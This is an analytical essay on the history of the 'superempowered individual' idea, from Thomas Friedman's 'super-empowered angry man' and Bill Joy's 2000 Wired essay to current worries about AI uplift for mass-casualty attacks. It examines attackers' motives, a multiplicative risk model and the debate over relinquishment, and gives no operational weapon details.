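# The "superempowered individual": from Thomas Friedman and Bill Joy to AI misuse

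## What the idea claims and what it assumes about motive

A superempowered individual is a person whom technology enables to do harm, or good, on a scale that once required a state. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman popularised the phrase at the end of the 1990s with his "super-empowered angry man". In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in Wired of what he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction, which would need no large facilities or rare materials. Security writers, philosophers and AI companies have since taken up versions of the idea. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will give the ability to kill millions to people who have the motive but lack the skill.

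Killing many thousands of people has usually taken an army, a weapons programme or control of a government. Each requires the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse, leak or bungle the job. If technology does their work, the attacker no longer needs their consent. Friedman wrote in *The Super-Story* (2002) that individuals can increasingly act on the world stage "unmediated by a state". He meant benefactors as well as killers, but nearly all the later argument concerns killers.

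The weapons at issue are mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Biological weapons get the most attention because an agent that passes from person to person can keep spreading without further effort by the attacker. A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without belonging to a group or taking direction from one. Joy and Amodei both write of "individuals or small groups" together, but the distinction matters because a cult with members, money and a laboratory has means that a lone actor does not.

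### A short chronology

- 1972: *Superviolence* (1972), a report on threats to civil society in the United States, examines how domestic attackers might use nuclear, chemical or biological devices. It considers political extremism, severe mental imbalance and criminal gain as motives.
- July 1996: after the bombing at the Atlanta Olympics, Friedman, in *Unknown Killer Prowls Information Highway*, describes an anonymous attacker who can "disturb the sleep of an entire globe" with a small pipe bomb.
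- April 1999: Friedman (1999) publishes *The Lexus and the Olive Tree*, which he wrote, as Friedman (2001), in *The Impact of Globalization on World Peace*, recalled, in 1998 and 1999. The "Super-Empowered Angry Man" is already in it, as a summary by getAbstract shows.
- 27 October 1999: Friedman uses the phrase in a speech, from which Beckett (2001), in *super-empowered*, a post to a mailing list, copied a long extract.
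- March 2000: Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" reaches readers in the April issue of Wired. The Register (2000) was discussing it by 17 March.
- 13 September 2001: two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Friedman tells his readers that America faces a world war against "super-empowered angry men and women".
- 2007: Fabius Maximus' *Empowered individuals* (2007), a blog post, credits Friedman with coining the term and names the strategy writers John Robb and Thomas Barnett among those who ran with it.
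- 2017 to 2019: the physician John Sotos publishes a mathematical model of the danger, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the name "apocalyptic residual" to the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
- 26 January 2026: Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports on Amodei's new essay, which applies Joy's warning to AI.

Friedman's phrase was in print about eleven months before Joy's essay, but the worry is older than both. Joy added a claim about what limits an attacker. In 1972, an attacker who wanted a nuclear device still had to get fissile material out of the nuclear industry, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to use the technologies of the new century.

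### Two neighbouring claims

The idea of the superempowered individual concerns the most harm that one person could do if he set out to. People often confuse it with the claim that terrorists in general are becoming deadlier, which concerns totals and averages, such as deaths per year or per attack. Deaths from terrorism could fall for twenty years while the maximum harm one person could do rose, and a decade of deadly truck bombings would not be evidence that this maximum had changed.

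In a column reprinted by the police news site Police1, Friedman wrote that "Real terrorists don't want to kill a lot of people" and that they use limited violence to draw attention to a cause and build pressure for a specific aim. He thought Osama bin Laden was different because bin Laden did want many deaths. If Friedman is right about that, most terrorism falls outside the idea because it lacks the motive. An article in War on the Rocks uses the phrase differently. It predicts that AI will "super-empower" small groups by giving them increasingly autonomous weapons that pick out their targets, and it contrasts this with destruction on a catastrophic scale. That prospect is serious, but a group could be able to kill a chosen minister without being able to kill a whole city's population.

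The misuse of weapons by states is also a separate matter. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) distinguishes the two dangers by their source. In the "easy nukes" case, almost anyone can build a devastating weapon, and among so many able people a few will have apocalyptic motives. In the "safe first strike" case, only powerful states have the weapon, and the danger comes from incentives that would lead even a normal leader to use it. Bostrom notes that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of able actors would be no great cause for alarm. The same rate would be much more worrying if the ability spread through a population. The record of state weapons programmes is therefore good evidence about what is technically possible, but hardly any evidence about what a private person would choose to do.

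### From a population to an attack

How many attacks should one expect? The answer is a product of five terms:

expected successful attacks = number of people × share who are able × share of those who want mass death × share of those who choose this means and persist × share of those who succeed

Ability here means the skill, knowledge and materials that an attack needs. The persistence to see it through is part of the fourth term. Motive is what the attacker wants to achieve, including whether he wants many deaths. Each share applies only to the people left from the step before, so the third term is the rate of murderous intent among people with the ability, which may differ from the rate in the general population.

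In a hypothetical world of eight billion people, 1,000 can carry out some attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing. The expected number of people both willing and able is the product, 0.001. If technology raises the number of able people to 100 million, about one person in 80, and the chance of being willing stays the same, the expected number rises to 100. This 100,000-fold increase comes entirely from ability, since nobody has become more violent.

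The later terms reduce the number. Suppose only one in a hundred of the people who are willing and able would choose this method over a gun or a truck and stay with the project to the end, and one in ten of those would succeed.

| Expected number of people who | 1,000 able people | 100 million able people |
|---|---|---|
| are able and willing | 0.001 | 100 |
| also choose this means and persist | 0.00001 | 1 |
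| also succeed | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

If these people decide independently, an expected number of 100 makes it almost certain that at least one person is both willing and able. With an expected number of 1, the chance is 63 per cent, and with 0.1 it is below 10 per cent. A sceptic might assume that only one in 10,000 willing people would choose this means and persist. In that case, 100 million able people would yield an expected 0.01 persistent attackers, even before counting failures. The conclusion therefore depends on the spread of ability and, just as much, on guesses about how many able people are willing and how many of those would choose this means and persist.

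AI affects the product through uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI model. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei estimated that, as of mid-2025, models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Tripling the last term in the example would raise it from 0.1 to 0.3. A model that gave people an ability they lacked could increase the product far more, because the second term has much more room to grow.

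Formal models of AI risk use the same kind of multiplication but treat motive differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates risk as the yearly frequency of attacks, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the harm it does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded, so help with an early stage raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For biology, however, the paper works out only the chance of success and gives no value for the frequency of attacks, which is the term that depends on motive. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has separate terms for the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year, and says that new AI-enabled threats could change either. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*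 (2026), which concerns a biological AI model, lists the intention to attack as the first of seven steps to a biological attack.

### Fixed supply

The step from 0.001 to 100 kept the rate of willingness constant. This is the fixed-supply assumption, which holds that some small share of people will always want mass death. Bostrom states it almost as a law, writing that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". The reasons he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and the wish to see what would happen.

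Decent evidence suggests that the share is above zero. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* cites RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that meant to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries, though it adds that such aims are "by no means common among terrorists". But the share need not be constant. Bostrom argues that after a first attack of this kind, the act would be a familiar option everywhere, making others more likely to choose it. The astronomer Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes to shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation, which makes sense only if the number of willing people can fall.

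The rate also depends on what people would have to be willing to do. Presumably far more people would kill ten strangers than ten million, so one cannot simply use a figure drawn from ordinary murder or mass shootings as the third term.

### Independence

The example also applied the same rate to 1,000 specialists and 100 million ordinary people. This relies on the independence assumption, that gaining the ability does not change whether a person wants to use it.

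Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, builds this into his mathematics. He multiplies *E*, the number of entities that control a means of ending civilisation, by *P*, the yearly probability that any one of them triggers it. He assumes that *P* is the same for every entity and doesn't change as *E* grows. The chance of at least one trigger within *y* years is then 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median time until the first is roughly 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses this formula with *P* set at one in a million. If 180,000 people can make a plague that ends civilisation, the median survival time is 3.8 years. If the work also takes serious capital, so that only 2,755 entities can do it, the median is 251 years. As in the worked example, the rate is fixed, so the result changes only with the number of those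 able to act.

(Sotos assumes as well that the entities act independently of one another. That is a different condition, which rules out copycats and conspiracies, and it can fail while the independence assumption holds.)

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some people may seek the ability because they already want to kill, and Sotos considers the extreme case of a person who learns the technique in order to end civilisation. For that person *P* is 1, and the expected survival time drops to nothing. Conversely, long training may filter out or settle people who would do such a thing, and Amodei thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated for roughly this reason. If he is right, one in a million is too high for today's specialists, and their good behaviour so far is poor evidence of how people would behave if everyone had their skills.

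### Take-up

The remaining assumption, the take-up assumption, is that people who want to kill will choose the deadliest means within reach and carry out the attack. In the example, making this assumption means counting all 100 willing and able people as attackers instead of only one.

The essayist Gwern, in *Terrorism is not effective*, gives a reason to take the lower figure seriously. He argues that mass murder is quite feasible without the techniques terrorists resort to, and that terrorists ignore better methods found in history. If violent people already pass over deadlier options, adding one more should change less than the number of people able to use it suggests. Amodei calls a version of this argument the best objection to his own view, though he does not think it is safe to rely on.

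By contrast, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), two researchers on unconventional weapons, find in *Existential Terrorism* that several violent groups have shown an interest in harming humanity as a whole, and that their ambition has "vastly outweighed their capability". These groups lacked the ability, so a technology that supplied it would matter a great deal. The two findings are compatible, because Gwern describes terrorists in general, while Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a few extreme groups. Which finding is the better guide depends on who gains ability from the technology.

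## Thomas Friedman's "super-empowered angry man"

When car bombs killed more than 200 people at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on 7 August 1998, Friedman assumed that a government had helped. In a column that the broadcaster RFE/RL (1998) quoted in its press review, he wrote that nearly simultaneous bombings in two countries usually required "at least the help of a state intelligence service". He attributed the hatred behind the attacks to America being the most powerful country in the world, throwing its economic weight around, and uprooting traditional societies with its cultural exports. Seven months later, in *A Manifesto for the Fast World* (1999), an essay for the New York Times, he still traced resentment of America to its power and culture, but he no longer mentioned help from a state. His example of a "super-empowered" individual was Osama bin Laden, whom the American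 government had by then blamed for the bombings.

Technology had hardly changed in those seven months, but Friedman now had a different view of who could carry out such an attack and a theory of world politics that included the attacker.

### Three balances of power

Friedman sets the theory out most fully in *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999), which he revised for the 2000 paperback. He argues that during the Cold War, anyone who wanted to act on the world did so through a state, and the balance that mattered was between states. In his account, that balance survives, with the United States on top, but globalisation (the integration of markets, states and technologies) has added two more. One is between states and financial markets, which he credits, rather than a rival government, with bringing down President Suharto of Indonesia in 1998. The other is between states and individuals, because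 barriers to movement have fallen and networks let one person reach governments and markets directly.

Friedman's theory concerns only how far an individual can reach, so the individual need not be violent. Some of these people are "quite angry", he writes, and some "quite wonderful". One of the wonderful ones is Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for her work towards an international ban on landmines. She organised about 1,000 human rights and arms control groups against the opposition of major powers, and said her secret weapon was "E-mail". Another example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that a few people ran from Greenwich, Connecticut. They meant no harm, but they built up financial bets larger than China's foreign reserves, and when the bets went wrong in 1998 their bankers had to rescue the fund to prevent a wider collapse.

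This example already presents a group as an individual. In *The Super-Story*, Friedman adds that nearly 120 governments endorsed the landmine treaty, so Williams needed a thousand organisations and most of the world's states to succeed. E-mail made it much easier to bring them together, which did increase her power. But she still had to win their consent, which a lone killer would not have to do.

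Later in the book, Friedman presents the super-empowered individual as a threat. He argues that a Stalin had to take control of a state before he could do great harm to the world, whereas today's Super-Empowered Angry Man can use the tools of globalisation to attack a superpower himself. Friedman thinks those tools help him in two ways: news of even a small attack now unnerves people everywhere at once, and miniaturisation makes weapons lighter. The publicity makes an attack more frightening but not deadlier. Only some of Friedman's examples involve serious violence. The first are hackers who took over the New York Times website in September 1998 and demanded the release of a jailed hacker. The violent ones are the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, "the Osama bin Laden gang", the Unabomber and "the Ramzi Yousef group in New York". Of these, only the Unabomber, an American who posted bombs to his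 victims, worked alone.

### Ramzi Yousef's message

Friedman calls Yousef the "quintessential" super-empowered angry man. Yousef led the group that exploded a van bomb under the World Trade Center on 26 February 1993, killing six people and injuring more than a thousand. In the San Diego speech of October 1999 that Beckett copied, Friedman asked whether Yousef had wanted a Palestinian state in Brooklyn or an Islamic republic in New Jersey. He said he had reread the court records, and that Yousef wanted to blow up the two tallest buildings in America, "Period." In the book, he writes that Yousef had no message except to rip up the one America was sending to his society.

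The bombers had explained themselves. Four days after the explosion, the New York Times received a letter from the "Liberation Army Fifth Battalion" demanding that the United States end all military, economic and political aid to Israel, break off relations with it and stop interfering in the internal affairs of Middle Eastern countries. The letter threatened more attacks, on civilians as well as soldiers, if these demands were not met, according to the Associated Press's *Letter to Paper Sets Blame for N.Y. Blast*. It also argued that the Americans who died were worth no more than the people whom American weapons were killing. The Jewish news agency JTA, in *Protest over U.S. Policy on Israel Emerges As Motive in N.Y. Bombing* (1993), reported the letter as the first definite evidence of a political motive. Friedman's joke about Brooklyn depends on looking for the aim in the wrong place,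 since the demands concerned the Middle East, where one would expect a man who considered himself a Palestinian to want change.

Friedman could reply that Yousef did not write the letter, which *The World Trade Center Bombers (1993)* (Parachini, 2000) traces to Nidal Ayyad, a chemical engineer in the group. The FBI found a copy on Ayyad's office computer. But Yousef also used the Liberation Army name. When he was arrested in Pakistan in 1995, he had a letter signed by the "Liberation Army Chief of Staff", and he later described the Liberation Army to an Arabic newspaper as an international movement.

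Yousef spoke in court in January 1998, and Friedman reprints the speech at length. Yousef cited the atomic bombing of Japan, the firebombing of Tokyo, the chemicals used in Vietnam and the embargoes on Iraq and Cuba. He said he was proud to be a terrorist as long as the terrorism was against the American government and Israel. The Minnesota Daily reported that his lawyer insisted the speech did not admit any personal involvement. The speech is political throughout, though Yousef was awaiting a life sentence and had every reason to make what he did look better.

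Friedman sides with the judge, Kevin Duffy, who told Yousef that he worshipped death and acted only to satisfy his ego. Duffy had overreached before, when he sentenced four of the other bombers in 1994 and declared that they had tried to kill everyone in one of the towers with poison gas. Parachini went through the trial evidence and found no physical support for the claim.

Friedman is right, though, that Yousef wanted mass death. Yousef told a Secret Service agent, Brian Parr, that he had meant one tower to fall into the other and cause 250,000 civilian casualties. Only about 100,000 people worked in or passed through the whole complex on a normal day, so the figure may be more of a boast than a calculation. Still, Parachini concludes that the main purpose was to kill and injure many Americans. He finds in Yousef a mixture of hatred and "personal affirmation" that Yousef justified with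 geopolitical reasons. The US Justice Department's abstract of Parachini's chapter simplifies this to revenge for American support of Israel.

Yousef had political demands and also wanted a great many deaths. This counts against Friedman's rule that real terrorists limit their violence because they are pursuing a specific aim. It also counts against inferring from Yousef's demands that he would have stopped short of a catastrophe if he had had the means to cause one.

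Yousef's group was short of money. The bomb cost about $10,000, the group used discount coupons to rent the van, and Yousef told Parr that they struck when they did because the money had run out. Friedman's favourite part of the story is that one of the bombers, Mohammad Salameh, went back to the rental agency to reclaim his $400 deposit. Friedman takes this as a perfect picture of men who exploit the modern world without absorbing its values. Parachini gives a simpler explanation, which is that Salameh apparently needed the money to leave the country. The FBI had already traced the van from a piece of wreckage and was waiting for him.

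Yousef also had help. He had trained at a camp in Afghanistan and had at least five accomplices and unidentified financial backers. Parachini nevertheless thinks state sponsorship unlikely. He describes a loose collection of people who drew inspiration and help from several militant groups without formally belonging to any. That supports Friedman's claim that such men no longer need a state. Friedman's claim that "so many people can be Ramzi Yousef" is much harder to accept. Few people have Yousef's training and contacts, and even he killed six people when he had wanted to kill many thousands.

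### Bin Laden as "a person"

Friedman's case for treating bin Laden as an individual rests on one example. In August 1998 the United States responded to the embassy bombings by firing cruise missiles "at a person" (75 in the book, 66 in the San Diego speech), each costing a million dollars. In *The Super-Story* Friedman calls this the first battle in history between a superpower and a super-empowered angry man, and 11 September 2001 the second.

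The Clinton administration, however, described the strikes as aimed at an organisation. In the address reposted as Daily Kos' *Speech by President Address to Nation on Terror*, President Clinton said that "the organization bin Laden leads" had planned, financed and carried out the bombings. The Pluralism Project's *Offensive Strike Targets Terrorists, Not Muslims* (1998) records that his administration was careful to say it was targeting terrorist organisations and their bases. The strikes hit camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan. The national security adviser Samuel Berger defended the choice of the factory that October in an article that The Washington Times (2005) later excerpted, and he referred to "the Osama bin Laden terrorist organization".

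Bin Laden acted through a substantial organisation, not on his own. The Canadian magazine Maclean's (1998) reported that American intelligence agents believed he kept a private army of 3,000 followers, and experts told the magazine that the embassy bombings had taken enormous resources and planning. He had a fortune, a refuge in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, and lieutenants to whom he could delegate. One of them, Mamdouh Mahmud Salim, was apparently trying to buy components for weapons of mass destruction when police arrested him in Germany in 1998, according to The New York Review of Books. Friedman knew a good deal of this. He mentions the satellite phones and the network, and quotes an e-mail whose author called himself "the media information officer of the East Africa cell".

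Bin Laden had also said what he wanted. Friedman himself wrote that bin Laden's constant theme was that America must leave the Arabian Peninsula and the wider Islamic world, because its way of life was "defiling the Islamic home". Bin Laden publicly called on Muslims to kill Americans. In *Our Missiles Won't Crush This Terrorist*, Smyth quotes him telling ABC News in May 1998 that many youths would follow Ramzi Yousef.

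The choice between "man" and "organisation" matters little for Friedman's point about states, because either way a private body had provoked a superpower into a military strike, and that deserved a name. But it matters a great deal for how many attackers one should expect. Friedman told his audience in San Diego that the really frightening thing was how many people today could be Yousef or bin Laden. Millions of people could have bin Laden's power if it came from a satellite phone and the Internet. If it came from 3,000 followers, a fortune and a friendly regime, hardly anyone could, and cheaper technology would raise the number only slowly.

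An organisation also has weak points that a lone actor lacks, since members can defect and hosts can expel it. Friedman's advice after the attacks of 11 September relied on these weak points. In his column of 13 September, Friedman (2001) argued that only the attackers' own societies could penetrate and deter such groups, so America had to make the governments that sheltered them act. This is sensible advice about organisations that depend on states, but it would be of little use against a man who needed no one's help.

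Describing a political aim as anger also leaves out useful information. A group's demands give at least a rough idea of whom it will attack next and which events will bring it recruits. Analysts at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, wrote a report on bin Laden that the National Security Archive has published. They traced the threat to deep discontent across a large part of the Islamic world, rather than to any one person or group, so they expected diplomacy to work best. They may have been too hopeful, but anyone who believes that the attackers want nothing will rule out diplomacy without considering it.

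### Where the anger comes from

Friedman traces the anger to a backlash against globalisation by people who feel that it has overwhelmed them or left them behind. They experience it as American, and they cannot keep it out of their homes, where it arrives by cable or satellite and sets children against their parents. He adds a strategic reason, which he takes from the Middle East expert Stephen P. Cohen. Militants used to believe that they had to overthrow their own governments before they could take on America, but now they see those governments as powerless and attack America directly. This reasoning is fairly coherent, which is in tension with the claim that these men have no message.

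Friedman argues that globalisation gives people both a greater incentive to hate America and greater power to act on it, so motive and ability grow together. The independence assumption would then understate the danger. Yet he also makes the fixed-supply assumption, writing that there will "always be a hard core" of Ramzi Yousefs whom no social programme could reform. He proposes isolating them by giving as many of the people around them as possible a stake in the new system.

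Friedman's evidence that the backlash causes killing consists mostly of conversations. A former Indian prime minister tells him about a granddaughter who turns down home-made pizza for Pizza Hut, and a Shanghai banker complains that his son knows too much about the Internet. Friedman grants that neither will turn violent, so the stories show that unease is common but don't explain why a handful of people commit murder. Yousef fits the theory badly. Friedman writes that such men see American values as "soulless consumerism", but the court speech he prints as an illustration is about bombings and embargoes and does not mention consumerism. Yousef had grown up in Kuwait among embittered Palestinian refugees and apparently studied electronic engineering in Wales, according to the encyclopedia entry *Yousef, Ramzi*. Israel explains his grievance better than consumerism does. Bin Laden, who talked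 of defilement, fits Friedman's theory better.

Friedman's account of the motive changed after 11 September. On 13 September he listed resentment of American influence, American support for Israel and the failure of the attackers' societies to master modernity, but added that many of them "hate our existence, not just our policies". Twelve days later he was struck that 19 men could be evil, educated and suicidal, a combination he had never seen in a large group. By 27 November he was describing the enemy as an ideology, "religious totalitarianism", which imams, rabbis and priests would have to help defeat. The angry men in his book had no full-blown ideology. If the killers of 2001 did have one, teachers could spread it or argue against it, and the number of people willing to kill for it would rise or fall accordingly.

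He was less sure what technology had contributed. His column credits the hijackers with "genius" at turning the networked world against America, and *The Super-Story* mentions a $500 satellite positioning device that can direct a hijacked plane. But in the column, an Israeli military official tells him that it is not that hard to learn to fly a plane once it is in the air, and that the hijackers never had to learn to land. On that view, the plot depended mainly on 19 people who were willing to die together. Even so, American strategy documents soon warned about small groups with catastrophic weapons.

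### Children and the power grid

In April 2026 Friedman returned to the subject, this time writing about attackers who use AI to hack infrastructure. Friedman (2026), in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, explains that Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 companies because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Within a month it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If such a tool became widely available, he writes, the power to hack any major infrastructure system would pass from intelligence agencies and private experts to every criminal, terrorist organisation and small country.

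The list is familiar until he adds that "kids could deploy this by accident". He says he is not exaggerating, and imagines a child who mentions after school that he and his friends took down the power grid, then asks what is for dinner.

Unlike Friedman's angry man, the child has no grievance against America or anyone else, and he has no part in the backlash against globalisation. The calculation of expected attacks therefore replaces the share of people who want mass death with a rate of carelessness, which is presumably far higher. Long-Term Capital Management was already an example of such carelessness in 1999, when Friedman worried mainly about angry men. Doubts about what terrorists want do not weaken this version of the argument.

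A child who causes a blackout by accident, however, would need much more from the technology than a determined attacker, who can supply skill and persistence where his tools fall short. The model would have to carry out the attack almost by itself and get past any safeguards its makers and the grid's operators had put in place. Friedman gives no example of this. Anthropic's announcement concerned a model's ability to find and exploit flaws, which doesn't show that a child could do so unknowingly. A blackout can also kill people, but it is a lesser harm than the death of a city.

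Friedman's remedies have changed along with the attacker he describes. In 1999 he wanted to give people a stake in globalisation so that fewer of them would sympathise with the hard core. In 2026 he and his adviser Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research director, want China and the United States to cooperate in keeping such models away from bad actors. Mundie proposes three measures that do not require knowing what an attacker wants: releasing the models only to the most responsible governments and companies, using the delay to repair vulnerable software, and moving critical services into protected networks.

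## Bill Joy's essay of April 2000

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) proposed a remedy that does not depend on what an attacker wants, 26 years before Mundie proposed one. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had tried out his ideas in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, which the academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). Much of the essay is about a different fear, that intelligent robots will displace humanity without anyone meaning harm. The argument about individuals takes up only a few paragraphs, but Amodei quoted from it in 2026.

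### Knowledge instead of plutonium

Joy begins with twentieth-century weapons. Building a nuclear weapon required practically unobtainable raw materials and information that governments protected, while biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activities. He argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) would remove these obstacles: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them."

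Joy then turned to self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, molecular machine or robot that can copy itself could keep spreading after a single release. Joy combined the two points in the term knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD) and foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

Joy's argument depends on both wide access to a weapon and the weapon's ability to replicate itself. A poison that anyone could make would give more people the ability to kill, but the harm wouldn't multiply if the poison stayed where it was released. A contagious germ would multiply the harm, but hardly anyone would have it if only a national laboratory could make it.

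Joy's argument also depends on a machine that turns designs into objects. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview from that April, he predicted that within 20 or 30 years people would have computers a million times as powerful and could manufacture whatever they designed, so that "crazy people" could build new diseases. He acknowledged to Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that geneticists in 2000 still had to do laboratory experiments and only dreamed of engineering organisms entirely by computer. KMD (knowledge-enabled mass destruction) was therefore a forecast about how far computers would replace skilled laboratory work. People can easily share a design, but each person needs years of practice to learn the laboratory skills. If the practical work stays hard, the number of people able to carry out an attack will grow much more slowly than the number who have read the design.

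### Kaczynski and *The White Plague*

Joy says very little about who his extreme individuals are or why they would want mass death. He gives two examples, one of them from a novel.

Joy discusses Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, because the inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto about people drifting into dependence on machines, and Joy saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski, a mathematician, killed three people with bombs over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane", which is his own opinion and not a court's finding.

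So Kaczynski appears both as a madman and as a man with an argument. The difference matters because if madness explains such killers, a roughly constant share of people may turn out that way, as the fixed-supply assumption requires, whereas if an argument moved him, the number of people like him could rise or fall with its appeal. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, the engineer Toth-Fejel (2000) took the second view. He wrote that Kaczynski "logically followed through on his premises", and he was scared that Joy accepted those premises.

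"We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy writes. This relies on the take-up assumption, since it supposes that Kaczynski would have started a plague if he had known how. His record is mixed evidence for that. He posted many of his bombs to particular people, and he used the threat of more to get two newspapers to publish his manifesto, which led to his capture when his brother recognised the ideas in it. He wanted the public to read his work, so he had a reason not to kill most people. But in 1979 he also put a bomb on an airliner, so he was willing to kill a planeload of strangers, though the bomb failed to bring the plane down. Joy does not discuss whether Kaczynski would have killed millions.

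The other example is the molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who goes mad after the senseless murder of his family and takes revenge by releasing a contagious disease that kills widely but selectively. Fiction can't show how common such people are, but the novel illustrates a problem with relying on long training to weed out dangerous people. The biologist acquires the ability to make such a disease years before he has a motive, and any biologist could be bereaved after training, however stable he was as a student.

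Joy also writes that "you need not be suicidal" to release a destructive nanotechnological device, because its maker could limit it to a certain area or to a genetically distinct group of people. If so, the possible attackers would include people who hate another group enough to destroy it but want to survive themselves, and they presumably far outnumber people who want everyone dead. But a selective weapon is harder to design than an indiscriminate one. Joy's claim also fits badly with his remark to Salon that anyone who releases something deadly into the environment probably can't call it back, because a weapon that its owner can't control threatens him too.

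Joy also feared accidents. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start "gray goo", a mass of self-copying molecular machines that would consume the living world. In interviews from 2000, he gave conflicting answers about whether accidents or deliberate misuse posed the greater danger. He told Salon that commercial companies did not worry him, and that he just did not want to reach the point where crazy people could do it. He told Walker that a James Bond megalomaniac concerned him less than "some sort of normal business venture" with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. The difference matters in practice because a company has an address, insurers and something to lose, which a man bent on revenge may not.

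### Relinquishment

Joy's remedy was relinquishment, by which he meant that society would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit its pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". He chose it after rejecting space colonisation and defensive shields. Colonising space, he argued, would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. Eric Drexler, whose books had popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a shield of molecular machines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it would attack the biosphere itself. He thought shields against engineered diseases and robots would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat.

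This conclusion depends on taking motive as given. Joy recommends the Dalai Lama's ethics of compassion and universal responsibility, but as a guide for societies choosing their technologies, and he offers no plan for making fewer people want to kill. The main way left to reduce expected attacks is to reduce the number of people able to carry them out. If knowledge alone makes them able, guarding uranium or inspecting factories will not help, and one has to restrict the knowledge. Someone who doubted that many able people would ever want mass death would have much less reason to give up research that, as Joy granted, might cure most diseases.

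To enforce relinquishment, Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering private companies and computer networks. Scientists would adopt a code resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He writes that the country had realised such weapons took enormous effort to create, but that terrorists or rogue states could then easily copy them.

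The precedent supports Joy's reasoning, but it is a poor model for enforcement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The United States also gave up only the weapons and kept its microbiology research, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up research that he expected to be phenomenally lucrative. The Register wrote at the time that his verification regime did not seem very practical.

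### Brown and Duguid: where the brakes are

Joy wrote that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) replied in *Don't Count Society Out* that he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. Brown had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and he and Duguid had just written a book about how society shapes technology.

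They begin with forecasts that went wrong for the same reason. In 1940 a physicist promised household uranium power and family nuclear rockets. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country got about 100. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators, Indian protesters and wary consumers held it back. The maker of StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it contaminated other crops.

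All of this is good evidence about companies, which need customers and permits, but a man who wants to release a disease needs neither. Public opinion can restrain him only indirectly, by slowing the spread of the tools he would use.

Brown and Duguid's argument about replication applies to him more directly. Nothing copies itself without a suitable environment, and people can change the environment. When humans are the host, they can organise against a disease through hygiene, health codes and case tracking. A virus that kills too efficiently also destroys its means of spreading. Laboratories monitor one another, which makes a release easier to trace and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. In a note on Kaczynski, Brown and Duguid grant that individuals who cut themselves off from others can pose a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole".

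That is a strong answer to Joy's fear of extinction, but it does not settle whether one person could kill as many people as a state can. For example, society would survive a plague that killed ten million before health officials stopped it. Brown and Duguid accept that people may do "savage things" with the new technologies, so they differ from Joy mainly about the worst outcomes. They also warn that exaggerating threats does harm, because frightened societies treat civil liberties as expendable.

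Joy told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that very few of the criticisms of his essay were well considered and that he stood by everything he had written. His later remarks are closer to Brown and Duguid than this suggests. He told Reiss that centralised government programmes did not work and that scientific communities had to police themselves. When Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, asked whether humanity would survive the next hundred years, Joy said he did not expect extinction, "though we could make a pretty big mess". By then he wanted to use insurance to build the price of catastrophe into the cost of doing business, so that the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell.

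### Merkle and Moravec: who would obey a ban?

The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle objected to relinquishment itself. In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he argued that it would only ensure that the most responsible people did not develop the technology. In his view, a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would not be effective at all, because the 0.01 per cent who ignored it would be the ones developing the technology.

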